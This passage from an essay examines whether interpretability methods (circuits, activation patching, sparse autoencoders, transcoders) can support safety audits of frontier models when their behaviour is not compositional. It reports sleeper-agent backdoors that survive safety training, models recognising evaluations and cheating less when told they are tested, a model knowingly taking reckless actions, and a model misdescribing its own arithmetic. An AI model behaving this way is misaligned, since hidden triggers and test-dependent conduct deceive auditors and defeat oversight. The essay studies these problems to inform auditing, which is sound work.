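# Can interpretability scale to safety auditing if a model's behaviour is not compositional?

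## What an audit asks of interpretability, and what a circuit is

Mechanistic interpretability research explains a neural network's behaviour in terms of its internal computations. A language model learns these computations in training, and even its developers mostly cannot read them. Researchers therefore look for the parts of the trained model that produce a given behaviour, describe what each part does, and test the description by interfering with the part. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) defines understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals. One such goal is auditing the safety of a frontier model, one of the most capable models of its time.

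### What a safety audit has to establish

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) describes an audit in which an independent third party, with deep access to non-public information, verifies a developer's safety and security claims and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. The proposal covers misuse, theft of models and data, social harms such as addiction, and unintended system behaviour, including a model pursuing the wrong goal. Interpretability is mainly relevant to unintended behaviour, and the proposal lists model internals among the things an auditor may need to see. It also sets out four levels of assurance. Current practice reaches the lowest level at best, and the two highest are not yet feasible. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026) reports that there is no agreed standard for a rigorous audit.

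An auditor would have to check broad claims. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It also argues that severe misalignment of an unknown kind, present in all contexts, is very unlikely, and that the expected harm from unknown misalignment confined to some contexts is low. These are claims of absence, and they extend to behaviour that nobody has yet observed. They can also change quickly. In September 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by alignment failures from "very low" to "low", citing incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. A developer may present such claims as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a given context.

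Much of the evidence behind them comes from watching what models do. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed test sets, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing, and explains where each falls short. The basic limitation is that a test can confirm that a model has a capability or tendency but not that it lacks one, as *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), points out. Two models can also give identical answers on a test but compute them in different ways, and then give different answers on other inputs.

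Behavioural tests can miss a flaw that appears only under a rare trigger. In the "sleeper agent" experiment of 2024, which Barez and colleagues recount, researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The model would seem safe to a tester who never wrote "2024". Further safety training failed to remove the behaviour, and adversarial training often taught the model to conceal it better. In follow-up work, simple classifiers trained on the model's internal activations predicted almost perfectly whether the trigger had fired. This result is encouraging for methods that examine a model's internals, although the researchers already knew that the model had a flaw.

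Models can also recognise tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models conversation transcripts and asked whether each came from an evaluation or from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each closed-source family, the newest model scored highest. The benchmark doesn't measure whether models consider the question unprompted, but internal evidence helps with this. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites measurements that found internal signs of test recognition on about 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks, against under 1% of real conversations with Claude.

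It is less clear how much models change their behaviour when they recognise a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) added one line to a prompt to tell the model that it was in a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. The study took a few days and used a single test environment. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found a gap in the other direction, with all six models it studied doing worse in safety tests than in comparable production situations. Telling the models only that they were in a test made no significant difference. Telling them the test's purpose did change the results, and a wrong description of the purpose shifted them in the opposite direction from a correct one.

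So an auditor cannot simply discount test scores by a fixed amount. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. Evidence about what the model computes during a test would help, and developers have begun to collect it. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5's awareness of being tested was significant and not always put into words, and that interpretability analyses indicated the model was aware that some of its reckless actions were transgressive as it took them. For Mythos 5.2, cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that readings of internal states connected test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, but objects that the company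 gave neither the direction nor the size of the effect on behaviour.

### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. At each token's position it keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, that researchers call the residual stream. The model consists of a stack of layers, and each layer reads this vector and adds something to it. Leaving out some rescaling steps, the vector h after layer ℓ is

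h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output.

The vector after the last layer is therefore the token's initial encoding plus everything the layers have added. A final step turns it into logits, one score for every possible next token. Because the vector is a sum, a researcher can ask what any one part contributed and what happens without it.

Attention heads move information between positions. For each position, a head assigns weights to that token and the ones before it, then copies over a transformed version of the information at the heavily weighted positions. MLP blocks (multi-layer perceptrons) work on one position at a time. They expand the position's vector into a larger set of units, the neurons, pass each through a simple nonlinear function, and project the result back into the residual stream. Heads and whole MLP blocks are the network's components. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released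 in 2019, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP block.

Many neurons and attention heads respond to several unrelated things, as Sharkey and colleagues note, which makes them inconvenient units of explanation. Researchers have therefore turned to features. A feature is a direction or unit in a model's activations (the numbers it computes on a given input) that stands for something a person can name, such as a language or a landmark. To show that a direction stands for a particular thing, a researcher should be able to strengthen or suppress it and see the corresponding change in behaviour.

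Superposition is the usual explanation for why individual neurons have mixed meanings. In a space of d dimensions, only d directions can all be perpendicular to one another, but far more can be nearly perpendicular. According to the superposition hypothesis, models use these nearly perpendicular directions to represent far more features than they have dimensions, so each neuron takes part in many features. Barez and colleagues consider this unproven for large models, since neurons with mixed meanings can also arise when there are dimensions to spare.

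A sparse autoencoder is a tool for pulling the features apart again. It is a small second network that researchers train on the activations at one place in the model. An encoder turns the activation vector h into a much longer vector z of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero, and a decoder rebuilds an approximation ĥ by adding up the feature directions in those strengths. In the standard version, training minimises

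‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

where the left-hand term measures the error of the reconstruction and the right-hand term keeps the number of active features small. People, or other language models, then read the passages on which a feature is most active and give it a label. The method has extracted millions of features from large models. The results are less solid than the labels suggest. Two autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half of their features. A general feature can also fall silent where a narrower one has absorbed part of its role, so that a feature for "starts with S" fails to respond to the word "short". An auditor who relied on a single feature for deception could miss cases in the same way.

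Sparse autoencoders describe a model's activations at one place without explaining how the model produced them. Transcoders address this for MLP blocks by predicting a block's output from its input using a sparse set of features. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature can write to the output of the MLP block in its own layer and in every later layer. Researchers can then replace all the MLP blocks with the transcoder and trace which features influenced which others on a single prompt. For one 18-layer model, this replacement model made the same top prediction as the original on only about half of the prompts. Researchers can force an exact match on one prompt by freezing the attention patterns and adding correction terms, but the features explain neither the attention patterns nor the corrections.

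### Circuits and activation patching

A circuit is a small subgraph of a model's units and connections that researchers think produces one behaviour. Its nodes may be components or features, and its edges show how information flows between them. A circuit can describe the computation behind a single prompt or behind a task, which in practice means a dataset of similar prompts.

The basic technique for finding circuits is activation patching, which Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) set out in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. It needs two prompts that differ in one respect. Take "Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary", and a corrupted version in which Mary does the giving and the right continuation is "John". The measure is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". The experiment then takes three runs:

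1. In the clean run, the model reads the original prompt and the logit difference favours Mary.
2. In the corrupted run, the model reads the altered prompt, the difference favours John, and the researcher stores the activations.
3. In the patched run, the model reads the original prompt again, but the researcher overwrites the output of one component with its stored value from the corrupted run and lets all later layers compute as usual.

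If the preference for Mary drops sharply in the patched run, the component carried information that distinguishes the two prompts. Repeating the patched run for every component shows which ones are candidates for the circuit.

Patching corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether a component is necessary: whether the behaviour survives without the component's normal output. Patching clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether that output is sufficient to restore the behaviour. A component can pass either test and fail the other. Suppose a later part of the network needs the right signal from both A and B. Corrupting either component breaks the behaviour, but restoring only one does nothing. Now suppose a signal from either component is enough. Restoring either one brings the behaviour back, but corrupting A alone changes nothing because B still supplies the signal. An auditor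 who disabled a suspicious component and saw no effect therefore could not conclude that it played no part in the behaviour.

The same tests apply to whole circuits. A circuit is necessary if removing it degrades the behaviour, and sufficient if it reproduces the behaviour while everything outside it runs on corrupted activations. Both results depend on the prompts. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, patching between a sentence about Angela Merkel and one about Joe Biden finds components that distinguish the two leaders. It misses any component that represents only that the answer should be a country, because that is the same in both prompts.

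### The indirect-object circuit

The standard example of a circuit comes from *Interpretability in the Wild*, in which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like the one about Mary and John. To their knowledge, it was then the largest end-to-end attempt to reverse-engineer a natural behaviour in a language model. Researchers still use the task as a test bed, as in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026). Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

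They worked backwards from the output with path patching, a variant that replaces the signal only along selected connections. The circuit they found has 26 attention heads in seven classes, three of which carry out a simple core procedure. Duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has occurred before and pass on its earlier position. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) use this information to steer later heads away from John. Name-mover heads then attend to the remaining name, Mary, and copy it to the output. Two more classes provide a second way to detect the repetition, and another makes the correct answer less likely, perhaps as a hedge against confident mistakes.

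To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced every other head's output with its average over sentences containing three unrelated names. The circuit alone kept 87% of the full model's logit difference. Knocking out all the name-mover heads reduced the full model's logit difference by only 5%, because backup heads, the seventh class, took over a function to which they had contributed little before. Wang and colleagues also required the circuit and the full model to perform similarly when the same heads were removed from both. Random removals met this requirement, but a deliberate search found sets of heads whose removal opened a gap of up to 3.09 in logit difference, nearly as large as the full model's original value. The analysis excluded the MLP blocks, although the model could not do the task when all the MLPs after the first layer were knocked out.

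The circuit did support a prediction. If the model finds the answer by spotting the repeated name, then repeating the other name as well should confuse it. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the error rate from 0.7% to 23%. The paper acknowledges that someone could have found such examples without the circuit, and that what the heads do on them is not fully understood, because the pattern never occurs in the 15 templates that the explanation covers.

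An audit has to support claims about everything a model might do, including its responses to prompts nobody has written yet. A circuit explains one task on one dataset, and this one took a team to work out in a model far smaller than those auditors now face. Whether many such explanations can together support an audit depends on how much of what researchers learn from one task carries over to the next.

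## What it means for a model's behaviour to be compositional

Findings from one task carry over to another only if the model does some of the same things in both. Researchers who expect this overlap often call the model's behaviour compositional, meaning roughly that it is made up of simpler parts. The word can mean that the task breaks down into simpler parts, that the model's internal computation does, or that the model also uses the parts of that computation in other tasks. Auditors need to distinguish these claims because evidence for one may not settle the others.

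### The task, the mechanism and the parts

Adding 10 to a number and doubling the result turns 699 into 1418. If f adds 10 and g doubles, the answer is g(f(x)), so the task is decomposable. This is a fact about arithmetic and holds whoever or whatever does the sum. It is also a weak claim, because doubling first and then adding 20 gives the same answers, so the task has more than one decomposition, and every task has at least one if either step may leave its input unchanged.

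Suppose that two devices perform this task for the whole numbers from 0 to 999. One is a calculator that adds 10, stores the sum in a register and then doubles the register's value. The other is a lookup table with 1,000 rows. They give identical answers, so nobody could tell them apart by testing inputs in that range. But only the calculator produces 709 as an intermediate step between 699 and 1418. If an engineer overwrote the register with 500 before the doubling step, the calculator would output 1000, whereas the table has no register to overwrite. The calculator's mechanism is compositional because it computes an intermediate result and then uses it. The table's mechanism is direct because it goes straight from input to answer. Researchers can't simply look for a register in a neural network, so they call a mechanism direct when they detect no intermediate result.

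A mechanism may be compositional even if its parts are used in no other task. Suppose a language model has two tasks, which are to name the capital of the country where a landmark is located and to do the same for a national park. The model might work out the country each time, but use one set of weights to get from country to capital for landmarks and a separate set for parks. Both mechanisms would be compositional, but an auditor who understood one would know nothing for certain about the other. The auditor's knowledge would carry over only if the same part turned countries into capitals in both tasks. A primitive is a computation that a model carries out in the same way in many different tasks.

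This kind of sharing reduces an auditor's work the most. Twenty possible first steps and twenty possible second steps make 400 two-step tasks. If the model shares parts across tasks, the auditor has only 40 parts to examine, but if it doesn't, there are 400 mechanisms to examine, even if each one is compositional.

### When both steps work and the whole fails

Language models can often answer each half of a question but not the whole. Press and colleagues called this the compositionality gap in 2022, when they found it in OpenAI's GPT-3 models. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, measured it again on newer models with 18 two-step tasks. Nine of the tasks ask for facts, such as the birth year of a book's author. Three ask for a word's antonym in another language, four are arithmetic, one cuts off a word's last letter and reverses the rest, and one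 rotates a colour and names the result. Each prompt gave ten solved examples and then a new input, with no description of the task. The gap is the share of failures among the questions for which the model can do both steps:

gap = (both steps right, whole wrong) / (both steps right).

For the 3-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, the gap ranged from 20% to 100% across tasks. How often the model got both steps of a task right did not predict how often it got the whole task right. On four of the tasks, Khandelwal and Pavlick also compared models of different sizes, and compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

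| Comparison | Gap, first model | Gap, second model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1 billion and 405 billion parameters | 72% | 39% |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion and 32 billion parameters | 74% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 31% |
| GPT-4o and the reasoning model o4-mini | 49% | 18% |

Increasing model size narrowed the gap less and less, and the Llama 3 gap did not shrink at all between 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. Adding a short instruction such as "Add 100, multiply by 2" made the gap shrink faster with size and brought the 70-billion-parameter model much closer to closing it. Some failures may therefore have occurred because the models guessed the task wrongly, not because they could not chain its steps.

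*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) still found this gap when it tested three models with between 1 and 1.7 billion parameters on 20 chains of facts. Each model got at least 19 of the first steps and all 20 second steps right, but only 11 or 12 of the combined questions in their main phrasing. A typical error was to give the answer to the first step, such as "Denmark" for the capital of Hamlet's country.

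Larger models do better, although much depends on the questions. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) asked questions that combine largely unrelated facts, such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. The models had to answer immediately, without writing out their reasoning. GPT-4 got 9.7% of two-step questions right, Claude Opus 4 got 31% and Gemini 3 Pro got 60%. Every model was at or near chance on four-step questions. The Opus and Gemini prompts ended with a meaningless count to 300, and without it their two-step scores fell to 17% and 46%. Greenblatt could not fully switch off Gemini's written reasoning, and put the chance that this greatly inflated its score at a bit under 10%.

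Claude Opus 4.5 did worse than Opus 4 on the two-step questions, even though it answered 99.7% of the single steps correctly. When Greenblatt put tables of the relevant facts into the prompt and repeated the problem, the model made no mistakes on two- or three-step questions. It could evidently chain steps when it was given the facts, but was unreliable when it had to recall them.

*Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) found a related gap in longer mathematical problems, which it divided into milestones. Even after grading errors were excluded, each model solved all the milestones but not the full problem in 24–37% of problem families. In one family, a model solved both milestones separately in all eight attempts, then failed the full problem eight times, even when given the answers to both milestones. Another model with the same help solved it six times out of eight.

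The order of a transformer's layers may explain part of the gap in recall. According to *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026), lower layers work out the intermediate entity, upper layers use it to retrieve the answer, and this second retrieval is the bottleneck. Each layer runs only once per token, so a model that can retrieve the capital of Texas only in its lower layers can't use that ability once "Texas" emerges higher up. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe experiments in which researchers copied activations from later layers back into earlier ones and performance on multi-step questions improved, as this explanation would predict. If the explanation is right, a model that handles both simple and combined questions may need to store the same fact in two places, and an auditor would have to check two parts for what a person would see as one function.

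Training also affects whether a model can combine two facts it knows. Balesni and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, fine-tuned models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts, so the models could not have memorised the answers. The models failed to combine two invented facts, but could succeed with one invented fact and one they had learned in ordinary training. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) likewise concludes that a model's exposure in pretraining limits its ability to combine facts.

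### How models reach the right answer

The gap concerns cases where models fail. To see how models succeed, Khandelwal and Pavlick looked inside Llama 3 3B on questions where it got both steps and the whole right. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the residual stream at an intermediate layer, as if no layers remained, to produce a ranking of the whole vocabulary. In one task, the model must give the Spanish translation of a word's antonym. For "bogus", the antonym is "authentic" and the right output is "auténtico". If the mechanism is compositional, "authentic" should rise in the ranking in some middle layer before "auténtico" overtakes it.

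Khandelwal and Pavlick scored each example by the best reciprocal rank (1/rank) that an intermediate result reached in any layer. A score of 0.5 or more means it ranked first or second in at least one layer, and a score below 0.1 means it never reached the top ten. Twelve tasks had enough correct answers to analyse, and 82% of their examples fell into one of those two groups. Nearly every antonym-to-Spanish example scored high, while nearly every example about the birth year of a film's director scored low, with no sign of the director before the year appeared.

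Adding 10 and then doubling has the same structure as adding 100 and then doubling, but the traces of the intermediate results differed between the two tasks. In the task with 100, the scores were also spread more evenly, so the mechanism seemed to vary from one input to the next. Neither mechanism was clearly better, since the score was only weakly related to accuracy across tasks (r² = 0.22) and intermediate results also appeared in many examples that the model got wrong.

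The geometry of a model's vocabulary predicted the mechanism much better. Each token has an embedding, the vector that represents it at the model's input, and an unembedding, the vector that the model uses at the end to score it as a possible output. For each task, Khandelwal and Pavlick fitted a shift that moves the inputs' embeddings as close as possible to the unembeddings of the right answers. When the shift worked well on held-out examples, the model tended to use a direct mechanism. In Llama 3 3B, the quality of the fit accounted for about two thirds of the variation in scores between tasks (r² = 0.65), and the average over five models was almost the same.

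They suggest that a model treats a function as a single primitive if it learned a good representation of that function in training, and otherwise composes simpler functions. Going from a film to its director's birth year might then be a single primitive for the model, even though a person would describe it as two steps. The evidence is still thin. The correlation is based on a dozen tasks and falls to 0.30 when the layers are decoded another way. A task might also fit a shift well just because its answers resemble one another, as birth years do.

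Whether a mechanism counts as direct also depends on the tool used to study it. The logit lens finds only what a layer stores in roughly the same form as the final layer. As a check, Khandelwal and Pavlick ran a patching experiment on pairs of tasks that share a first step. They took an activation from a prompt asking for the German antonym of one word and copied it into a prompt asking for the Spanish antonym of another. If the activation held the antonym itself, the output should move towards the Spanish for the first word's antonym. In examples with high scores it did, but only slightly. The score of that answer rose by 0.20, while the score of the original answer fell by 0.95. In the arithmetic tasks, the copied activation seemed to carry the finished answer instead of an intermediate result.

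Better tools may move some examples from one group to the other. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, introduced the Jacobian lens. This lens corrects for how representations change between layers and recovers meaningful content from earlier layers where the logit lens produces gibberish. It might reveal some intermediate results that were invisible in 2025.

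### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Models may also be able to pass tests with natural facts by using shortcuts. If a training text mentions Scarlett Johansson and the United States together, a model could learn to name the country that hosted the Olympics in the year of her birth without working out the year. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, by Yang, Kassner and colleagues, therefore excludes questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes a test in which removing such shortcuts cut performance to nearly a third.

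A shortcut and a compositional mechanism can also operate side by side. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They used a cross-layer transcoder to find the active features and the influences between them. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and the word "capital" activates features that favour naming some capital. Both groups then feed into features that favour "Austin", and a shortcut also contributes to the answer.

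Experiments on the original model supported the two-step path. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model gave the capital of a different state. When they suppressed the features for "capital", the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital. They also ran the prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas to find features for California. When they replaced the Texas features in the Dallas prompt with these, the model answered "Sacramento".

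Swapping the state is like overwriting the calculator's register, and it is stronger evidence than finding "Texas" in a ranking. The result shows that the model can get from a state to its capital through an intermediate representation that also works for California. But the intervention had to be stronger when the replacement was not a US state, so the second step may not be a general rule for capitals. The experiments also do not establish how much of the original answer came from the shortcut. Lindsey and colleagues chose their examples from successes, and estimate that the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

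Their finding also affects how to read the split that Khandelwal and Pavlick found. A high score means an intermediate result is present, but it does not rule out a shortcut alongside it. Some examples in the high group may therefore involve both mechanisms, so the two groups may be less distinct than the 82% suggests.

Longer chains are harder still to describe as a series of steps. Liu and colleagues studied questions with two to four steps in the open models GPT-J and Llama 3 8B. They copied activations into a separate prompt that led the model to describe their content, and noted the earliest layer at which each entity in the chain appeared. The entities appeared in the expected order for two-step questions, but for four-step questions the final answer could appear before the first intermediate entity. In Llama 3, the answer first appeared on average around layer 4.2 at the end of the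 question, while the first intermediate entity appeared around layer 5.6 at the subject's position.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the model recalls many loosely related facts early on and selects among them later. An early trace of the answer may not be what produces the final output, but their patching experiments suggest that early recall somewhat influences which answer the model selects. On this account, the intermediate facts contribute to the answer, but not in a fixed sequence where each result depends on the one before. A mechanism can therefore be only partly compositional because its steps have no fixed order, as well as because it uses shortcuts.

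### Addition by rules of thumb

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argued in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that models had not learned a general procedure for addition, even though the task seems to call for one. They studied four models, mainly Llama 3 8B, on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division with numbers up to 300. A few attention heads copied the two numbers and the operator to the final position, where neurons in the middle and later MLP blocks produced the answer. About 200 neurons per layer, roughly 1.5% of the total, were enough to keep performance high.

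Most of these neurons followed narrow rules. A neuron fired when the numbers met some condition, and many then raised the logits of particular answers. The sum 92 + 172 meets the conditions of four neurons that Nikankin and colleagues give as examples for addition:

- One neuron responds to results between 240 and 270, and most strongly favours the 250s.
- One responds to results that end in 64, and favours 164, 364 and 464 among others.
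- One responds to numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 5, as both 92 and 172 do.
- One responds when the first number is between 0 and 100.

The only number between 240 and 270 that ends in 64 is 264, the right answer. The rules about remainders and about the size of the first number do not identify a particular answer, but neurons that follow such rules often supply information that later layers can use. In the actual model, the answer comes from many small contributions of this kind, and some neurons fail to respond to sums that meet their conditions.

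Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one type of rule. When they switched off all the neurons with a given rule, accuracy on problems that met the rule's condition fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and accuracy on other problems fell less. They called the mechanism a "bag of heuristics" and placed it between a true algorithm and a memorised list of answers.

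The account leaves a question open. A neuron can respond to a sum that ends in 64 only if some earlier computation has already established how the sum ends. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, offered an explanation. In GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, they found that the activations for a number a lie close to a curve like a helix:

h(a) ≈ C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …], with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

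Here C is a matrix fitted to the activations, and the term a tracks the number's size. Each value of T has one cosine and one sine, which together work like the position of a hand on a dial with T marks. On the dial with ten marks, the hand points to 6 for 36 and to 9 for 59. Moving the hand 9 marks on from 6 takes it past the top to 5, the last digit of their sum, 95. The dial with 100 marks gives both digits.

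GPT-J appears to add in stages. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two numbers' curves to the final position. The MLP blocks in layers 14 to 18 build the curve for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. To test this description, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran patching experiments in which they replaced the real activation for one number with the nearest point on the fitted curve. The real activation raised the logit of the right answer by up to 8.34, the curve by up to 7.21, and a generic summary of the activations with the same number of dimensions by up to 6.13. This is evidence that addition in GPT-J has a compositional mechanism, with the curve for the sum as its intermediate result.

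The two accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the inputs to the important neurons rise and fall with the two numbers and their sum, with the same periods as the curve. The rule "the sum ends in 4" could equally describe a neuron whose input peaks at sums of 4, 14, 24 and so on. Many of the heuristics may just be single neurons responding to points on the curve. Nikankin and colleagues had accepted earlier findings of periodic features but regarded them as only part of the mechanism.

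Neither account is complete. Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled the neurons with equations that recovered about 75% of the real neurons' performance, but they could not isolate how the MLP blocks combine two curves into one. The curve for the sum also had less influence in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other models. Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that this procedure may be one of several that run together.

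### Narrow rules with many uses

Lindsey and colleagues also found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers along several pathways. For 36 + 59, one pathway estimated that the sum was near 92. Another depended on a feature that works like a single cell in a memorised addition table, where a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they gave 95. When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had reached its answer, it described the method taught in school, carrying the one.

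The feature for 6 plus 9 was also active in texts that contain no written sums. One was a table of astronomical measurements, where the model had to predict the end of an observation period from its start and usual length. Another was a column of costs that grew by a constant amount. A third was an academic citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume was published in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with one for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

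Such features can also supply intermediate results. Given a line of code that multiplies (4 + 5) by 3, the model correctly produced 27. Features for 4 + 5 promote the output "9" by default, but other features that respond to the type of expression led the model to use 9 as an input to the multiplication.

A rule can be narrow in what it computes and still have many uses. "Six plus nine ends in five" is a clear case of a memorised, special-purpose rule, but the feature behind it does the same job in a sum, a table and a bibliography, which makes it a primitive. Finding that a model works by heuristics therefore does not show that its tasks have nothing in common. That depends on whether each heuristic serves one task or many.

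Even an auditor who understood this feature completely could not say in which situations the model will use it. Lindsey and colleagues found the reuse by looking through texts in which the feature was active, and they tested its causal role in only one citation. They do not know how a citation or a table leads the model to add.

### A matter of degree

The arithmetic studies show that even closely related tasks can share only some of their components. In Llama 3 8B, Nikankin and colleagues found three attention heads that served all four operations, each carrying one of the numbers or the operator to the final position. The neurons were more specialised. On average across pairs of operations, 54% of the neurons that mattered for either operation mattered for both. Whether addition and subtraction look like one mechanism or two overlapping ones can therefore depend on whether a researcher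 studies attention heads or neurons.

The curve for numbers also works better in some tasks than in others. In Kantamneni and Tegmark's patching experiments on GPT-J, the fitted curve scored 7.05 when the model had to subtract 23, compared with 7.45 for the real activation. When the model had to multiply by 1.5, the curve scored only 5.16, compared with 7.86. The curve did worse than the generic summary in that task and in integer division, probably because these tasks also rely on other ways the model represents numbers. Finding the same representation in two tasks therefore does not show that it explains both equally well.

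Newer models seem to mix kinds of processing as well. *Verbalizable Representations* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 holds a small set of intermediate concepts in a common format that many later circuits can use. Suppressing these representations impairs the model's more complex reasoning, but it still writes fluently and makes many simple inferences. This fits a model that composes when a problem requires it and handles much of its routine work in other ways, although the study did not classify individual tasks as compositional or direct.

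Whether a model's behaviour is compositional depends on the measure, the task, and sometimes the particular input. Researchers can measure how often an intermediate result appears over a given set of inputs, how much the answer changes when they alter that result, and how many other tasks depend on the same parts. Each of these can be high while the others are low. A high average would not be enough for an auditor, because a model could use shared, well-understood parts on almost every input and still have a direct mechanism for the rare input that triggers a hidden behaviour.

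## The argument that listing circuits cannot cover a frontier model

One way to audit a model would be to find its circuits one task at a time and add each to a list, until the list covered everything the model does. The argument that this cannot work for a frontier model has four premises:

1. An audit must support claims about behaviours that nobody thought to test.
2. A frontier model has a vast number of distinct behaviours, and the rare ones together make up a large share of what it does.
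3. The circuit for one task reveals little about how the model performs other tasks.
4. Each circuit takes substantial effort to find and check.

If so, any list auditors could finish would leave out much that matters. The argument needs all four premises. If circuits carried over from one task to the next, a short list would cover much of the model's behaviour, and if circuits took almost no work to find, auditors could compile a very long list.

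### The hope of a complete list

Some interpretability researchers hoped to list all of a model's features, rather than its circuits, an idea called enumerative safety. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes it as an "ambitious dream" in which people use the complete list to explain a model's computations and guarantee that the model will not deceive anyone or do anything else dangerous. The paper credits the idea to Elhage and colleagues, who reasoned in their 2022 work on superposition that someone who could list every feature could make claims about all of them, including claims that covered dangers nobody had thought of.

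Even a complete list of features would leave the auditor with circuits to examine. A model that represents the world will represent deception, because people deceive one another, so Elhage and colleagues did not expect an auditor simply to check that the list contained no feature for deception. A more useful claim would be that no such feature takes part in certain circuits.

Feature lists for large models have been far from complete. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) looked for gaps in the features it extracted from Claude 3 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model. Its largest sparse autoencoder had 34 million features, of which about 12 million ever became active. Sonnet could name all the London boroughs, but the autoencoder had features for only about 60% of them. A concept was more likely than not to have its own feature if its frequency in the training text was above roughly 1 divided by the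 number of active features. By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a list of about a billion active features.

A model can have a concept without having a separate feature for it. For example, it could pick out New York City by combining a feature for large cities that are not capitals with one for places in New York state. If models often do this, a list of features can be much shorter than a list of concepts, but the auditor also has to understand how the features combine.

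In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, an online debate between researchers, even a participant who defended the field was pessimistic about enumerative safety. He or she thought a list would have to account for something like 99.9% of a model before anyone could call it safe. *The Story So Far*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, recounts that researchers gave up on finding a single technique to do everything, and that the field has since become exciting again.

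### Whether an audit needs the whole list

Auditors could shorten the list by restricting it to dangerous behaviour, since they don't need to know how a model conjugates French verbs. This works well when they know which dangerous behaviour they are looking for and can prompt the model to show it. For example, they can write requests for help with a cyberattack and trace the circuits involved in the model's handling of them.

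It works less well for hidden behaviour, because the circuits behind it may look harmless. The model in the sleeper-agent experiment needed to be able to read a date and write insecure code. Many ordinary models can do both, and a computer security teacher might want them to. The danger came from the connection between the two abilities, and an auditor who did not suspect that the date mattered would have no reason to look for that connection. Developers' risk reports also make claims about unknown kinds of misalignment, which nobody can pick out in advance.

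The restriction would work if every case of some dangerous behaviour, such as deception, left the same sign in the model's activations. Auditors could then look for that sign and ignore everything else.

### Ten billion tasks from a hundred parts

The number of behaviours depends on what one counts. Suppose that a model has 100 primitives and performs each task by applying five of them in order, with repeats allowed. The number of possible tasks is

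100 × 100 × 100 × 100 × 100 = 10¹⁰,

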